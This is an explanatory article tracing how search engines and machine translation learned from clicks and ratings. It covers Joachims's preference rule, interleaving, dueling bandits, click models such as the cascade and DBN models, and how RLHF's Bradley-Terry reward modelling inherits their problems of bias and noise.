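# Learning from user feedback in search and translation before chatbots, and what RLHF kept of it

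## Feedback, bias and logs: what a reader needs to know

Learning from user feedback means using people's reactions to a computer system to improve it. Search engines have done this with clicks since about 2002. In 2015, machine translation researchers began to train systems on ratings of individual translations. The best-known version today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a language model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT in 2022. Clicks, ratings and choices only partly reflect quality, and much of the research concerns what else influences them.

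### One translation, two stars

Facebook has let its users rate machine translations. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces the rating screen, which shows the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt", the translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and a row of five stars. A two-star rating would not show which word displeased the reader, what a correct translation would look like, or whether "Violent storm over the capital" would have earned four stars. Nguyen and colleagues note that with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twenty-word sentence has about 10^94 possible outputs, of which the system can try only one.

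Researchers call this bandit feedback, meaning that the system receives a score for the one output it showed and no information about the others. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trace the name to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can find out what a machine pays only by pulling its arm. In ordinary supervised training, the learner has a professional's reference translation and can measure any output against it. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes showing an output that looks second best to find out whether it is actually better. Online advertising has the same problem, because nobody can estimate how often people will click on a new advertisement without displaying it, and each display takes the place of an advertisement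 that already earns money.

The policy is the rule that picks the output, and it may be random. For the thunderstorm sentence, a policy might show the version with "heavy" 70% of the time, "violent" 20% and "severe" 10%. The usual notation is π(y | x), the probability that the policy picks output y given input x.

Updating a live system after every star rating is risky. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out that some feedback is malicious or unrepresentative, and that a learner that misinterprets it can get worse while people are using it. They give the chatbot Tay as an example. It is safer to store the feedback and train on it later. The system that was running when the feedback came in is then called the logging policy, and it may differ from the policy being trained.

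A simple log line holds the input, the output and the reward, such as a German sentence, the translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and a rating of two stars. To estimate from such lines how a new policy would do, an engineer also needs the output's propensity, which is the probability with which the old policy showed it. Dividing by the propensity corrects for the old policy showing some outputs more often than others. The log may not record the propensity, and even a recorded one may be of no use because, as Kreutzer and colleagues note, production systems always show their most likely output to spare users worse ones. Under this deterministic logging, if the system always chooses "heavy" for this sentence, the log never shows how users would rate "violent" in its place. More ratings of the same translation don't help, so the only evidence about "violent" is indirect, from other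 sentences in which the word occurs.

Star ratings are explicit feedback, a judgment that the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that someone else interprets as a judgment. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) suggests counting it in a translation's favour when a user copies it and against it when a user corrects it. Such signals are easy to collect and don't interrupt anyone, but they are hard to interpret. A user who changes "heavy" to "violent" may have been happy with the rest of the translation. A lack of reaction is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clicks, copies and skips, and names two obstacles. Implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples, and some responses are more likely than others to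 draw a reaction. Someone who did not copy a chatbot's answer may have found it useless, or may have read it, understood it and closed the window.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Readers often disagree about the quality of a translation. Nguyen and colleagues examined 7,200 sentences, each scored by several crowd workers, and found that a translation with an average score of 50 can easily receive individual scores anywhere between 20 and 80. This random disagreement is called noise, and its effect shrinks as ratings accumulate. They also describe a problem they call skew, in which some non-expert raters give very low scores even to passable output and others give high scores to be encouraging. Skew is a form of bias because it pushes scores in a particular direction, and collecting more ratings does not remove it.

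Suppose careful judges would on average give translation A 3.5 stars and translation B 3.2, so A is better. Single ratings have a standard deviation of one star, so the average of n ratings has a typical error of 1/√n stars, or 0.2 stars for 25 ratings and 0.05 for 400. If A runs on a shopping site whose visitors rate everything half a star too low, and B runs on a news site whose visitors rate accurately, A's ratings will centre on 3.0, below B's 3.2. The table gives the chance that A still gets the higher average rating.

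| Ratings of each translation | Noise only | Noise, plus half a star of bias against A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 8% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

If noise were the only problem, more ratings would make it clear that A is better, but with the bias they make B look better. An engineer with 400 ratings is therefore more likely to choose B than one with 25, whose ratings might still favour A by chance.

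The half-star error distorts the comparison only because it is confined to one site. If every visitor to both sites marked half a star too low, A would still score higher. If both sites chose between A and B by coin toss, harsh visitors and accurate visitors would each see the two translations about equally often, and the harshness would only add noise. A rater's harshness can therefore be bias or noise depending on how the system chose what to show that rater, which is why the missing log entry matters.

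Search engines cannot freely randomize their results, because a ranking is meant to put the result that looks best on top. People look more at the top results, so their clicks partly confirm whatever order the engine had already chosen. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) gives the standard warning that a ranking model trained on such clicks without a correction will perpetuate their bias and may amplify it.

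### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

One advantage of asking for a pairwise preference instead of a rating is that a judge who marks everything half a star too low can still tell which of two translations is better. But the judge has to look at two outputs. Sokolov and colleagues tested their single-score learner against an adapted version of a "dueling bandits" method that Yue and Joachims published in 2009. They observed that two-output feedback takes twice as much effort and that users of a real product may not be willing to give it.

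The usual way to turn many such choices into a score for each item is the Bradley-Terry model. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* lists the original source, a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in the statistics journal *Biometrika*. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later survey, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable areas of application for comparisons of this kind, and mentions a bibliography from 1976 that already had some 400 entries. The model gives each item a single number r, its strength, and sets

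P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Let r_A be 1.2 and r_B be 0.2. Then exp(r_A) is about 3.32 and exp(r_B) is about 1.22, so A wins with probability 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so 11.2 against 10.2 also gives 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher score an 88% chance of winning.

Fitting the model means working back from choices to scores. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A, the score gap that makes this result most likely is ln(73/27), or about 1. In language model training, a neural network produces the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the loss that training reduces as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the judge picks A and 1.31 when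 the judge picks B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

The model captures only the difference between two answers, so two terrible answers can produce the same data as two excellent ones. Ratings do fix the absolute level, which Kreutzer and colleagues count as an advantage. A more important limitation here is that the formula accounts for noise but not for bias. It treats the 27 dissenters as chance variation around a true gap. Suppose instead that A and B are equally good, but A is longer and judges choose the longer answer 73 times in a hundred. The fitted gap would again be about 1, and a hundred thousand more comparisons would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Lambert lists a preference for verbosity among the known biases of preference data.

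### BLEU, and RLHF in outline

Translation researchers often had no users to ask, so they used an automatic score instead, usually BLEU. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences, normally up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. The original scale runs from 0 to 1, but most papers multiply the score by 100, according to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Neural metrics have since proved closer to human judgment, according to *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024). In the 2017 shared task that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised, a server kept the reference hidden and returned only a BLEU score for the one translation each system had submitted, which simulated a user's rating without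 the inconsistency of human ratings.

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that established this procedure, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which also include training on tasks with checkable answers.

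Lambert calls the reward in this last step "bandit-style" because one score covers the complete answer. The translation system that got two stars also received a single score, but from a person rather than a model of people's preferences. A reward model can score answers that no person has seen, so it supplies the scores missing from bandit feedback. It also passes on any bias in the comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended the same method for translation, calling it a reward estimator, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much bias it might introduce or how much noise it might remove.

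### Three research communities

Researchers on these problems came from three fields with separate conferences. Search belongs to information retrieval, whose main conference is SIGIR. *Recent Advances in the Foundations and Applications of Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), a tutorial on correcting for bias in clicks, cites many papers from SIGIR and its companion conference on theory. Machine translation belongs to computational linguistics, also called natural language processing (NLP), whose conferences include ACL, EMNLP and, specifically for translation, WMT. RLHF grew out of deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error, whose researchers publish mostly at the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

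Citation counts give some reason to think ideas moved slowly between fields. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and found that an index of how widely the field cites other fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that NLP, machine learning and computer vision each cite their own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they spread their citations evenly. Neither study can show what happened to a particular idea about clicks, because both count whole fields, and information retrieval is not one of the three communities in the second.

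The papers on feedback give mixed evidence on how connected these fields were. The translation researchers took their motivating example from online advertising and, as the dueling bandits comparison shows, borrowed a rival method from outside their field. Nguyen and colleagues opened their 2017 abstract by calling machine translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", years before ChatGPT. But Lambert's short history of RLHF goes from agents that people trained by scoring their actions to Atari games and then language models, and mentions neither search engines nor machine translation. Lambert says the selection is deliberately narrow, so the omission is only weak evidence against a connection.

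To judge which lessons about bias, noise and logging passed between these communities, a reader needs to check what the later papers cite, what their methods do about each problem, and whether the old failures reappeared in their results. A missing citation does not settle the question, because two groups can reach the same idea independently. A lesson can also be dropped for a good reason. For example, a laboratory that pays people to compare two answers side by side has little use for a correction designed for ten links on a results page, at least until it starts to train on its own users' clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

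## Clicks as comparisons between results, 2002–2012

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used an older experiment to show why the simplest way to learn from clicks, counting each one as a vote for the page, fails. LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, had run with three ranking methods. People who judged the results thought the methods differed substantially in quality, but the average position of clicked links was almost the same for each (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04).

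Joachims's explanation was that users look at only the first ten or so links and click on the most promising of those. Even a bad page of results has a most promising link, while the best page for a query gets no clicks if it is ranked 10,000th. A click is therefore much stronger evidence of how a link compares with its neighbours than of how good it is in absolute terms.

### From clicks to a ranking function

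In Joachims's main example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. Someone who reads from the top must have passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, so link 3 probably looked better than link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably looked better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The rule is to prefer a clicked result to every unclicked result above it, which gives five preferences for this search. The click on link 1 gives none because nothing is above it, and the rule gives no preferences involving links 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

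To learn from such pairs, Joachims adapted the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. The ranking version gives each page d a score w·Φ(q, d) for query q. Here Φ(q, d) is a list of numbers describing how well the page fits the query, such as the overlap between the query and the page's title, and w is the list of weights that training adjusts. For every preference of page i over page j, the constraint is

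w·Φ(q, d_i) ≥ w·Φ(q, d_j) + 1 − ξ_ij, with ξ_ij ≥ 0.

The preferred page should score at least 1 point higher than the other, and the slack ξ_ij measures any shortfall. Training chooses the weights w to minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_ij. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the learner could widen every gap by multiplying all the weights by ten. The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls count. Some slack is unavoidable because clicks contradict each other. Using slack also makes the problem solvable, because finding the weights that break the fewest preferences is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

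If the preferred page scores 1.5 points higher, the slack is zero. If it scores only 0.3 higher, the slack is 0.7, and if it scores 0.5 lower, the slack is 1.5. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two scores matters. But the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the preferred page's lead grows, while the slack stays at zero once the lead reaches 1.

Joachims tested the method on Striver, a search engine that pooled the top 100 results from Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot and reordered them. From 31 October 2001, about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. By 20 November it had collected 260 queries with at least one click, and Joachims trained the ranking function on those. Striver then merged the learned ranking with a rival ranking on each results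 page until 2 December, without showing which ranking each link came from.

Users clicked on more links from the learned ranking on 29 queries and on more from Google on 13. On another 46 queries they clicked equally often on both or not at all. The learned ranking also won by 18 queries to 4 against MSNSearch, and by 21 to 9 against a simple merger of the five engines' lists. All three differences were statistically significant. The test showed that clicks from a few hundred queries could fit a ranking to the people who clicked. The learned weights favoured pages from CiteSeer, an archive of scientific papers, which suited this group, so Joachims's ranking would not necessarily beat Google for other users.

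### Where people looked

The preference rule depends on people reading down the page and seeing the results they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested this with eye tracking in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and the tracker produced usable data for 29. The second phase had 22 participants, 16 with usable data. Of those 16, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of results reversed. No participant suspected any manipulation.

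On average, users did read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results almost at once, and attention dropped sharply after the fifth or sixth, where most screens required scrolling. Before clicking the third result, users looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time. So the assumption behind the rule is roughly right, though users never saw some of the results it counts as skipped.

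The first two results got nearly equal attention, but the first got far more clicks. It might have been the better result, so the researchers asked separate judges to compare the two. On normal pages where the judges preferred the first result, users who clicked on just one of the pair chose the first in 19 of 20 cases. Where the judges preferred the second, users still chose the first in 5 of 7. When the top two were swapped, users chose the one shown first in 10 of 17 cases, even though the judges preferred the second. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, meaning that people click on the top result partly because they trust the search engine to have put it there. The counts are small, but the swapped pages make it hard to attribute the pattern to the quality of Google's ranking.

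They also reported a "quality bias". On reversed pages, users clicked on worse results, which ranked 3.27 on average in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 on the other pages. This finding is less secure, because a later user study, *Using Clicks as Implicit Judgments*, varied the quality of search results and found that clicking did not change systematically with it.

The researchers then tested several ways of turning clicks into preferences. The table gives the percentage of those preferences that matched the judges' view of which result was better, compared with 50% for guessing.

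| Preference rule | First phase, normal order | Second phase, reversed order | Second phase, all orders, judged on the full web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over all skipped results above | 80.8 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| Last clicked result over all skipped results above | 83.1 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
| Clicked result over a skipped result directly above | 82.3 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2 | 28.6 | 64.3 |
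| Clicked result over an unclicked result directly below | 84.1 | 70.0 | 67.4 |

Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time in the first phase, so Joachims's 2002 rule, at 80.8%, came fairly close to what explicit judgments could offer. It also stayed accurate when the results were shown in reverse order. The last rule in the table has the best score on normal pages, which is misleading because its preferences always agree with the order Google had already chosen. Even if users had blindly clicked the first link every time, the rule would have scored 62.4%. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) extended the approach to users who reword a query and search again, and found that preferences between results from the different searches were accurate too.

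### Every preference points upwards

Preferences for a clicked result over skipped ones above it always favor the lower result. A learner can therefore satisfy every preference in the log by reversing the original ranking, giving the tenth result 10 points, the ninth 9, and so on down to 1 for the first. This is true even if the original ranking was excellent, because a user who clicks on the first result and leaves satisfied produces no preferences.

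The 81% accuracy describes only pairs in which a user skipped a result, so it does not prevent this error. The error is a bias caused by which comparisons get into the data, so more clicks would not remove it.

Striver's learner could have come close to the upside-down solution, because its inputs included each page's rank in Google and the other engines. As a safeguard, Joachims added 50 constraints to the training data for every clicked page, each ranking it above a page picked at random from the pool. Users mostly click near the top, so these constraints tend to support the original order. Joachims wrote that they stabilised the result and kept the new ranking fairly close to the old ones. In the "support vector machine" search, the user's clicks supply five preferences and the safeguard supplies 150. The clicks could not settle how far to trust the old ranking, so that was largely the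 engineer's decision.

### Interleaving

A way around this is to use clicks to compare two whole rankings. Interleaving does this by showing every user a mixture of results from both, whereas an A/B test, the usual method for comparing two versions of a website, shows version A to some users and version B to others. Striver's live test was an early example of interleaving.

1. The search engine runs both ranking methods on the user's query.
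2. It merges the two lists so that, however far down the user reads, the page has drawn almost equally on the top of each.
3. The user clicks, without knowing which method supplied which result.
4. The engine counts the clicks that fall among the top results of each original list, going equally deep into both.

Joachims worked through the merged list for "support vector machine", in which the user clicked links 1, 3 and 7. A dash marks a result outside that ranking's first eight.

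| Merged position | Result | Place in A | Place in B | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel Machines | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Support Vector Machine | 8 | 2 | |
| 3 | SVM-Light | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | An Introduction to Support Vector Machines | – | 3 | |
| 5 | Support Vector Machine and Kernel Methods References | 3 | – | |
| 6 | Archives of a mailing list | – | 4 | |
| 7 | Lucent Technologies demo | 4 | – | Yes |

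The user has passed the top four results of both rankings by link 7. The user clicked three of A's top four and only one of B's, so A wins this query. The user's trust in high positions affects both rankings about equally.

This way of merging can unfairly favor one of two nearly identical rankings. Say A lists pages x, y, z and B lists y, z, x, and a user clicks on one page at random. A click on x counts for A, but a click on y or z counts for B, which ranks each of them one place higher. B wins two times in three, even though the user has no preference. Team-draft interleaving avoids this by choosing results the way captains pick teams. In each round a coin toss decides which ranking goes first, the engine takes the best remaining result from each in turn, and a click counts for the ranking that supplied the result. In this example x always comes from A, y always from B, and z from either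 with equal chance, so random clicking gives a tie on average.

In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims compared interleaving with simpler measures on the search engine of arXiv.org, the online archive of scientific papers. They made the engine's ranking worse in several ways, so that they knew in advance which of two rankings was better, and then checked whether users' behaviour revealed the difference. None of the eight absolute measures they tried, such as the number of clicks per query, did so reliably with the amount of traffic they had. Two forms of interleaving gave accurate and consistent answers. The researchers' main explanation, according to a blog post about the experiment, *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), is that interleaving gives searchers the easier task of expressing a relative preference.

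The arXiv result might have held only for scientists, or only for deliberately damaged rankings. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, tested interleaving on Microsoft's web search, with much smaller differences in quality. They found that interleaving with 50,000 page views was about as reliable as having experts judge the results of 5,000 queries. In 2012, *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* extended the comparison with expert judgments to data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature. More recently, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reported ten live experiments on product search with a bias-corrected form of the method. It was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing, and its results correlated highly with those of the A/B tests, which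 is evidence that the more sensitive method was not measuring the wrong thing.

### Dueling bandits

Interleaving picks the better of two rankings. A search engine has endless possible rankings, and every test of a poor one costs some users a worse page. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, asked how to search through them while showing users as few bad results as possible. The learner tries two options at a time, w and w′, and finds out only which one won, with no score for either. The chance that w wins is

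P(w beats w′) = ½ + ε(w, w′),

where ε lies between −½ and ½. If 60% of users prefer w, then ε is 0.1.

Regret measures what the search costs. Let w* be the best ranking function available, which the learner does not know. After T duels the regret is

Δ_T = Σ [ε(w*, w_t) + ε(w*, w′_t)], summed over t = 1 to T.

If 60% of users would prefer the best function to the first contender and 70% would prefer it to the second, that duel adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. The regret stops growing only when both contenders are as good as the best function.

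The algorithm takes small random steps. It compares the current weights with a version nudged in a random direction. If the nudged version wins, the current weights move some way in that direction, and otherwise they stay put. Because the two contenders are always close together, no user sees a wild experiment. Yue and Joachims proved that for large enough T the expected regret is at most

2λ_T √(26RdL) T^(3/4),

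where R limits the size of the weights, d is their number, L measures how sharply users' preferences change as the weights change, and λ_T approaches 1 as T grows. Total regret keeps rising, but more slowly than the number of duels, so the limit on average regret per duel shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Halving it takes sixteen times as many duels.

The proof assumes that each ranking function has a hidden value, that the difference between two values determines the odds of winning, and that the values change smoothly with the function's weights and have only one peak. With one common choice for the odds, the second assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Real rankings violate the third because a small change in the weights can abruptly make two pages swap places, so Yue and Joachims also ran simulations on Microsoft search data, using a program to simulate the users. After ten million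 duels, the algorithm scored up to 0.596 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. A ranking support vector machine with access to preferences between individual documents scored 0.612. The scores are close, given how little each duel reveals, but the simulated users all had the same preferences, unlike real users.

The same year, *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) treated the simpler case of a fixed list of options and gave an algorithm whose regret is the lowest possible up to a constant factor. Both methods need a live system and users willing to take part in the duels. An engineer with only last year's click log cannot interleave the results after the fact and has to infer from the clicks what people probably saw.

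## Models of how users look and click, 2007–2015

A click model estimates from a click log which results users looked at. Most click models start from the examination hypothesis, which Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, trace to a 2007 paper by Matthew Richardson and colleagues on predicting clicks for new advertisements. It says that users click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and that position determines how likely they are to look:

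P(click) = P(looked at, given position) × P(relevant, given query and document).

"Relevant" has a narrow meaning here. It means that the title and summary would make a user who saw them click.

Suppose document A has a relevance of 0.4 and sits at rank 1, where every user looks. Document B has a relevance of 0.6 and sits at rank 2, where half of users look. In 1,000 searches, A gets 400 clicks and B gets 300, so ranking by raw clicks puts the less relevant document first. Dividing each document's click rate by the share of users who looked at it gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which restores the correct order.

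The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many users look at each rank. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that average click rates at each rank would provide this estimate only if the engine ordered its results at random. Suppose all users look at rank 1 and half look at rank 2, and the average relevance of results is 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 2. The click rates will be 50% and 12.5%, and an engineer comparing them would conclude that only a quarter of users look at rank 2. B, with its click rate of 30%, would then have a corrected relevance of 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

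Comparing the same page at different ranks is a safer way to measure how rank affects clicks. If 40% of users click a page at rank 1 and 20% click it at rank 2, the drop can't be due to the page. Search engines change their rankings constantly, so many pages move. For a page that never moves, the click log alone isn't enough to separate relevance from the chance of being seen. A page clicked by 30% of users could have a relevance of 0.6 and be seen by half of them, or a relevance of 0.3 and be seen by all of them.

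### Estimating looks and relevance together

The position-based model gives each rank one probability of being seen, θ, and each document one relevance, r, for a given query. Neither appears in the log, but each would be easy to calculate if the other were known. Both are therefore usually estimated with expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from guesses and improves them in turns. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) work through the algebra in *CLAX*.

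In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the current guesses to estimate what happened each time. A click settles the matter, since the user must have looked and found the result relevant. If there was no click, the probability that the user looked anyway is

θ(1 − r) / (1 − θr).

If B is shown 100 times at rank 2 and 30 users click, 70 do not. With guesses of θ = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the expected split of those 70 is 20 who looked at B and did not like it, 30 who did not look but would have liked it, and 20 who did not look and would not have liked it. So the probability that a user who did not click had looked is 20/70, or about 29%.

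The maximisation step treats these estimates as data. The share of users who looked at rank 2 becomes (30 + 20)/100 = 0.5, and B's relevance becomes (30 + 30)/100 = 0.6. Both match the guesses, so the algorithm stops. With worse guesses, it would repeat the two steps until the numbers stopped changing. In a real log, the average for rank 2 covers every document shown there, and the average for B covers every rank at which B appeared. This overlap lets the algorithm separate whether users looked at a result from whether it was relevant.

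### What happened when Microsoft swapped results

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested whether position really explains who looks. For some users of a major search engine, they swapped two neighbouring results on the first page, such as the first and second or the ninth and tenth. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), a later review, the comparison drew on more than 100,000 data sets. The researchers compared four hypotheses, along with a simple logistic regression:

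- Position has no effect, and clicks depend only on the result.
- Some users click on the first result whatever it is.
- Attention declines with rank, as in the position-based model.
- Users read from the top, click on the first worthwhile result and leave.

The last of these is the cascade model. A user reaches rank i only by rejecting everything above it, so

P(click at i) = r_i × (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_{i−1}).

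If A is ranked above B, 40% of users click on A and leave, so B gets clicks from 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 36% of users. If the engine swaps the two, A gets clicks from only 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 16%. Below a poor result with a relevance of 0.1, A would get 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 36%. The position-based model must predict the same click rate for A below B as below the poor result, because A is at rank 2 in both cases.

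The cascade model predicted the effects of the swaps best overall, and the declining-attention model was barely better than assuming no position bias. The cascade model's predictions were excellent for swaps of the first and second results, good for the second and third, and unremarkable for the third and fourth. From the fourth result down, it did worse than the model with no position bias.

Craswell and colleagues attribute this to weak position effects and rare, variable clicks at lower ranks. The 2013 review suggests that the kind of query matters too. Someone looking for a particular website wants one result, usually near the top, while someone researching a subject may want several. In *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, Guo, Liu and Wang (2009) attribute most of the cascade model's problems at lower ranks to its assumption that users click only once per search.

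Guo and colleagues also call the swap experiment convincing but hard to reproduce, because it requires changing a live search engine's results. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) later used swaps to study the clickable answers that a search engine offers when it asks what a user meant, and found a different result. Neither the cascade model nor the declining-attention model predicted clicks much better than assuming no bias. Bias still seemed to be present, and differences in the size of the answers helped predict it. The cascade model's success therefore depends on the page layout, and the model works best for the top few links in a list.

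### Users who keep reading after a click

Guo and colleagues removed the cascade model's limit of one click per search by adding, for each rank, a probability that a user who clicks there will go on to look at more results. In their log from July 2008, sessions with at least one click averaged 1.14 clicks, so the cascade assumption was wrong for a minority of searches. Their model and later ones differ mainly in how they describe what users do after a click.

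The user browsing model grew out of Dupret, Murdock and Piwowarski (2007), in *Web Search Engine Evaluation Using Clickthrough Data and a User Model*. They proposed that people give up after a long run of unattractive results, so the chance of looking at a result depends on its distance from the last click. Dupret and Piwowarski (2008), in *A user browsing model to predict search engine click data*, developed the idea into a model that uses both the rank of the result, i, and the rank of the last click above it, p:

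P(click at i) = θ(i, p) × r.

Suppose 90% of users look at the fifth result if they have just clicked on the fourth, but only 40% do if their last click was on the first. If the fifth result has a relevance of 0.5, meaning that half of the users who look at it click on it, it will get clicks from 45% of the first group and 20% of the second. A page of ten results has 55 such probabilities of looking, because the result at rank i has one for each of the i − 1 higher results that could have been clicked last, and one for "no click yet".

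EM works almost as it does for the position-based model. For results without a click, the expectation step uses the same formula with θ(i, p) in place of θ. The maximisation step then averages the estimated probability of a look for each combination of rank and last click, and the estimated relevance for each document.

The user browsing model measures attraction, meaning whether the title and summary draw a click, but does not separately measure satisfaction with the page behind the link. Someone who clicks on the first result and finds the answer leaves the same record as someone who clicks on it and gives up, and both records lower the model's estimate of how many people look further down.

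### Attraction and satisfaction

Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network model, developed at Yahoo, separates whether a result attracts a click from whether the page satisfies the user. Each page has an attraction probability a and a satisfaction probability s. A user looks at the first result and clicks with probability a. After a click, the page satisfies the user with probability s, and a satisfied user stops. A user who isn't satisfied, whether or not they clicked, goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up. A page's relevance is a × s, the probability that a user who sees the result clicks on it and is satisfied.

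A page with a misleading title might have a = 0.8 and s = 0.2, for a relevance of 0.16, while a useful page with a dull title might have a = 0.4 and s = 0.7, for a relevance of 0.28. The misleading page gets twice as many clicks from the people who see it, but the model ranks the useful one higher. The cascade model is the special case in which s and γ are both 1. The new model can also learn from sessions in which the user clicks on the first result and leaves, while Joachims's preference rule produces no preferences from them.

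Satisfaction is hidden, so EM has to infer it from what users do next. Take a page with only two results, and a user who clicks on the first and not the second. Let the current guesses be s = 0.5 for the first result, a = 0.4 for the second, and γ = 0.9. Three things could have happened after the click:

- The user was satisfied and stopped, with probability 0.5.
- The user was dissatisfied and gave up, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
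- The user was dissatisfied, looked at the second result and did not want it, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27.

These add up to 0.82, so the probability that the first page satisfied this user is 0.5/0.82, or 61%. If the user had also clicked on the second result, that probability would be zero. With ten results there are many more possible histories, and the forward-backward algorithm adds them up in one pass down the list and one pass back up. The maximisation step then sets a to a page's average estimated attraction over all the times it was shown, and s to its average estimated satisfaction over all the times it was clicked, with a small adjustment that keeps a few observations from producing extreme values. Chapelle and Zhang chose γ by trial, and 0.9 gave the best predictions.

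The model was almost as accurate with γ set to 1, and it no longer needed EM. This setting assumes that users never give up, so the last click must have satisfied them and they saw nothing below it. If a page appears at or above the last click 100 times, gets 40 clicks, and is the last click 10 times, then a is 0.4 and s is 0.25, leaving aside the small adjustment. However, the model counts someone who gives up after clicking a bad page as satisfied with it.

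Considering the other results on the page can improve click predictions. For example, British users searching for "myspace" normally saw uk.myspace.com first and www.myspace.com second, and only 11% clicked on the second. When ranking changes put www.myspace.com first, 97% clicked on it. A logistic model based on position predicted 21%, since moving from second to first roughly doubles a page's clicks on average. The dynamic Bayesian network model predicted 95% because it accounted for how the excellent result at rank 1 had reduced clicks at rank 2.

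Chapelle and Zhang then ranked pages using only click estimates and compared the rankings with editors' judgments. On a standard measure with a maximum of 1, their model scored 0.748, the cascade model 0.73 and the logistic model 0.705. A ranking function of the kind search engines used, with hundreds of other signals, scored 0.795. Attraction accounted for nearly all of their model's score, which fell only to 0.744 without satisfaction, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they also counted clicks on advertisements and on the "next page" link, satisfaction made a larger and significant difference, presumably because a user who asks for another page of results is probably not satisfied yet.

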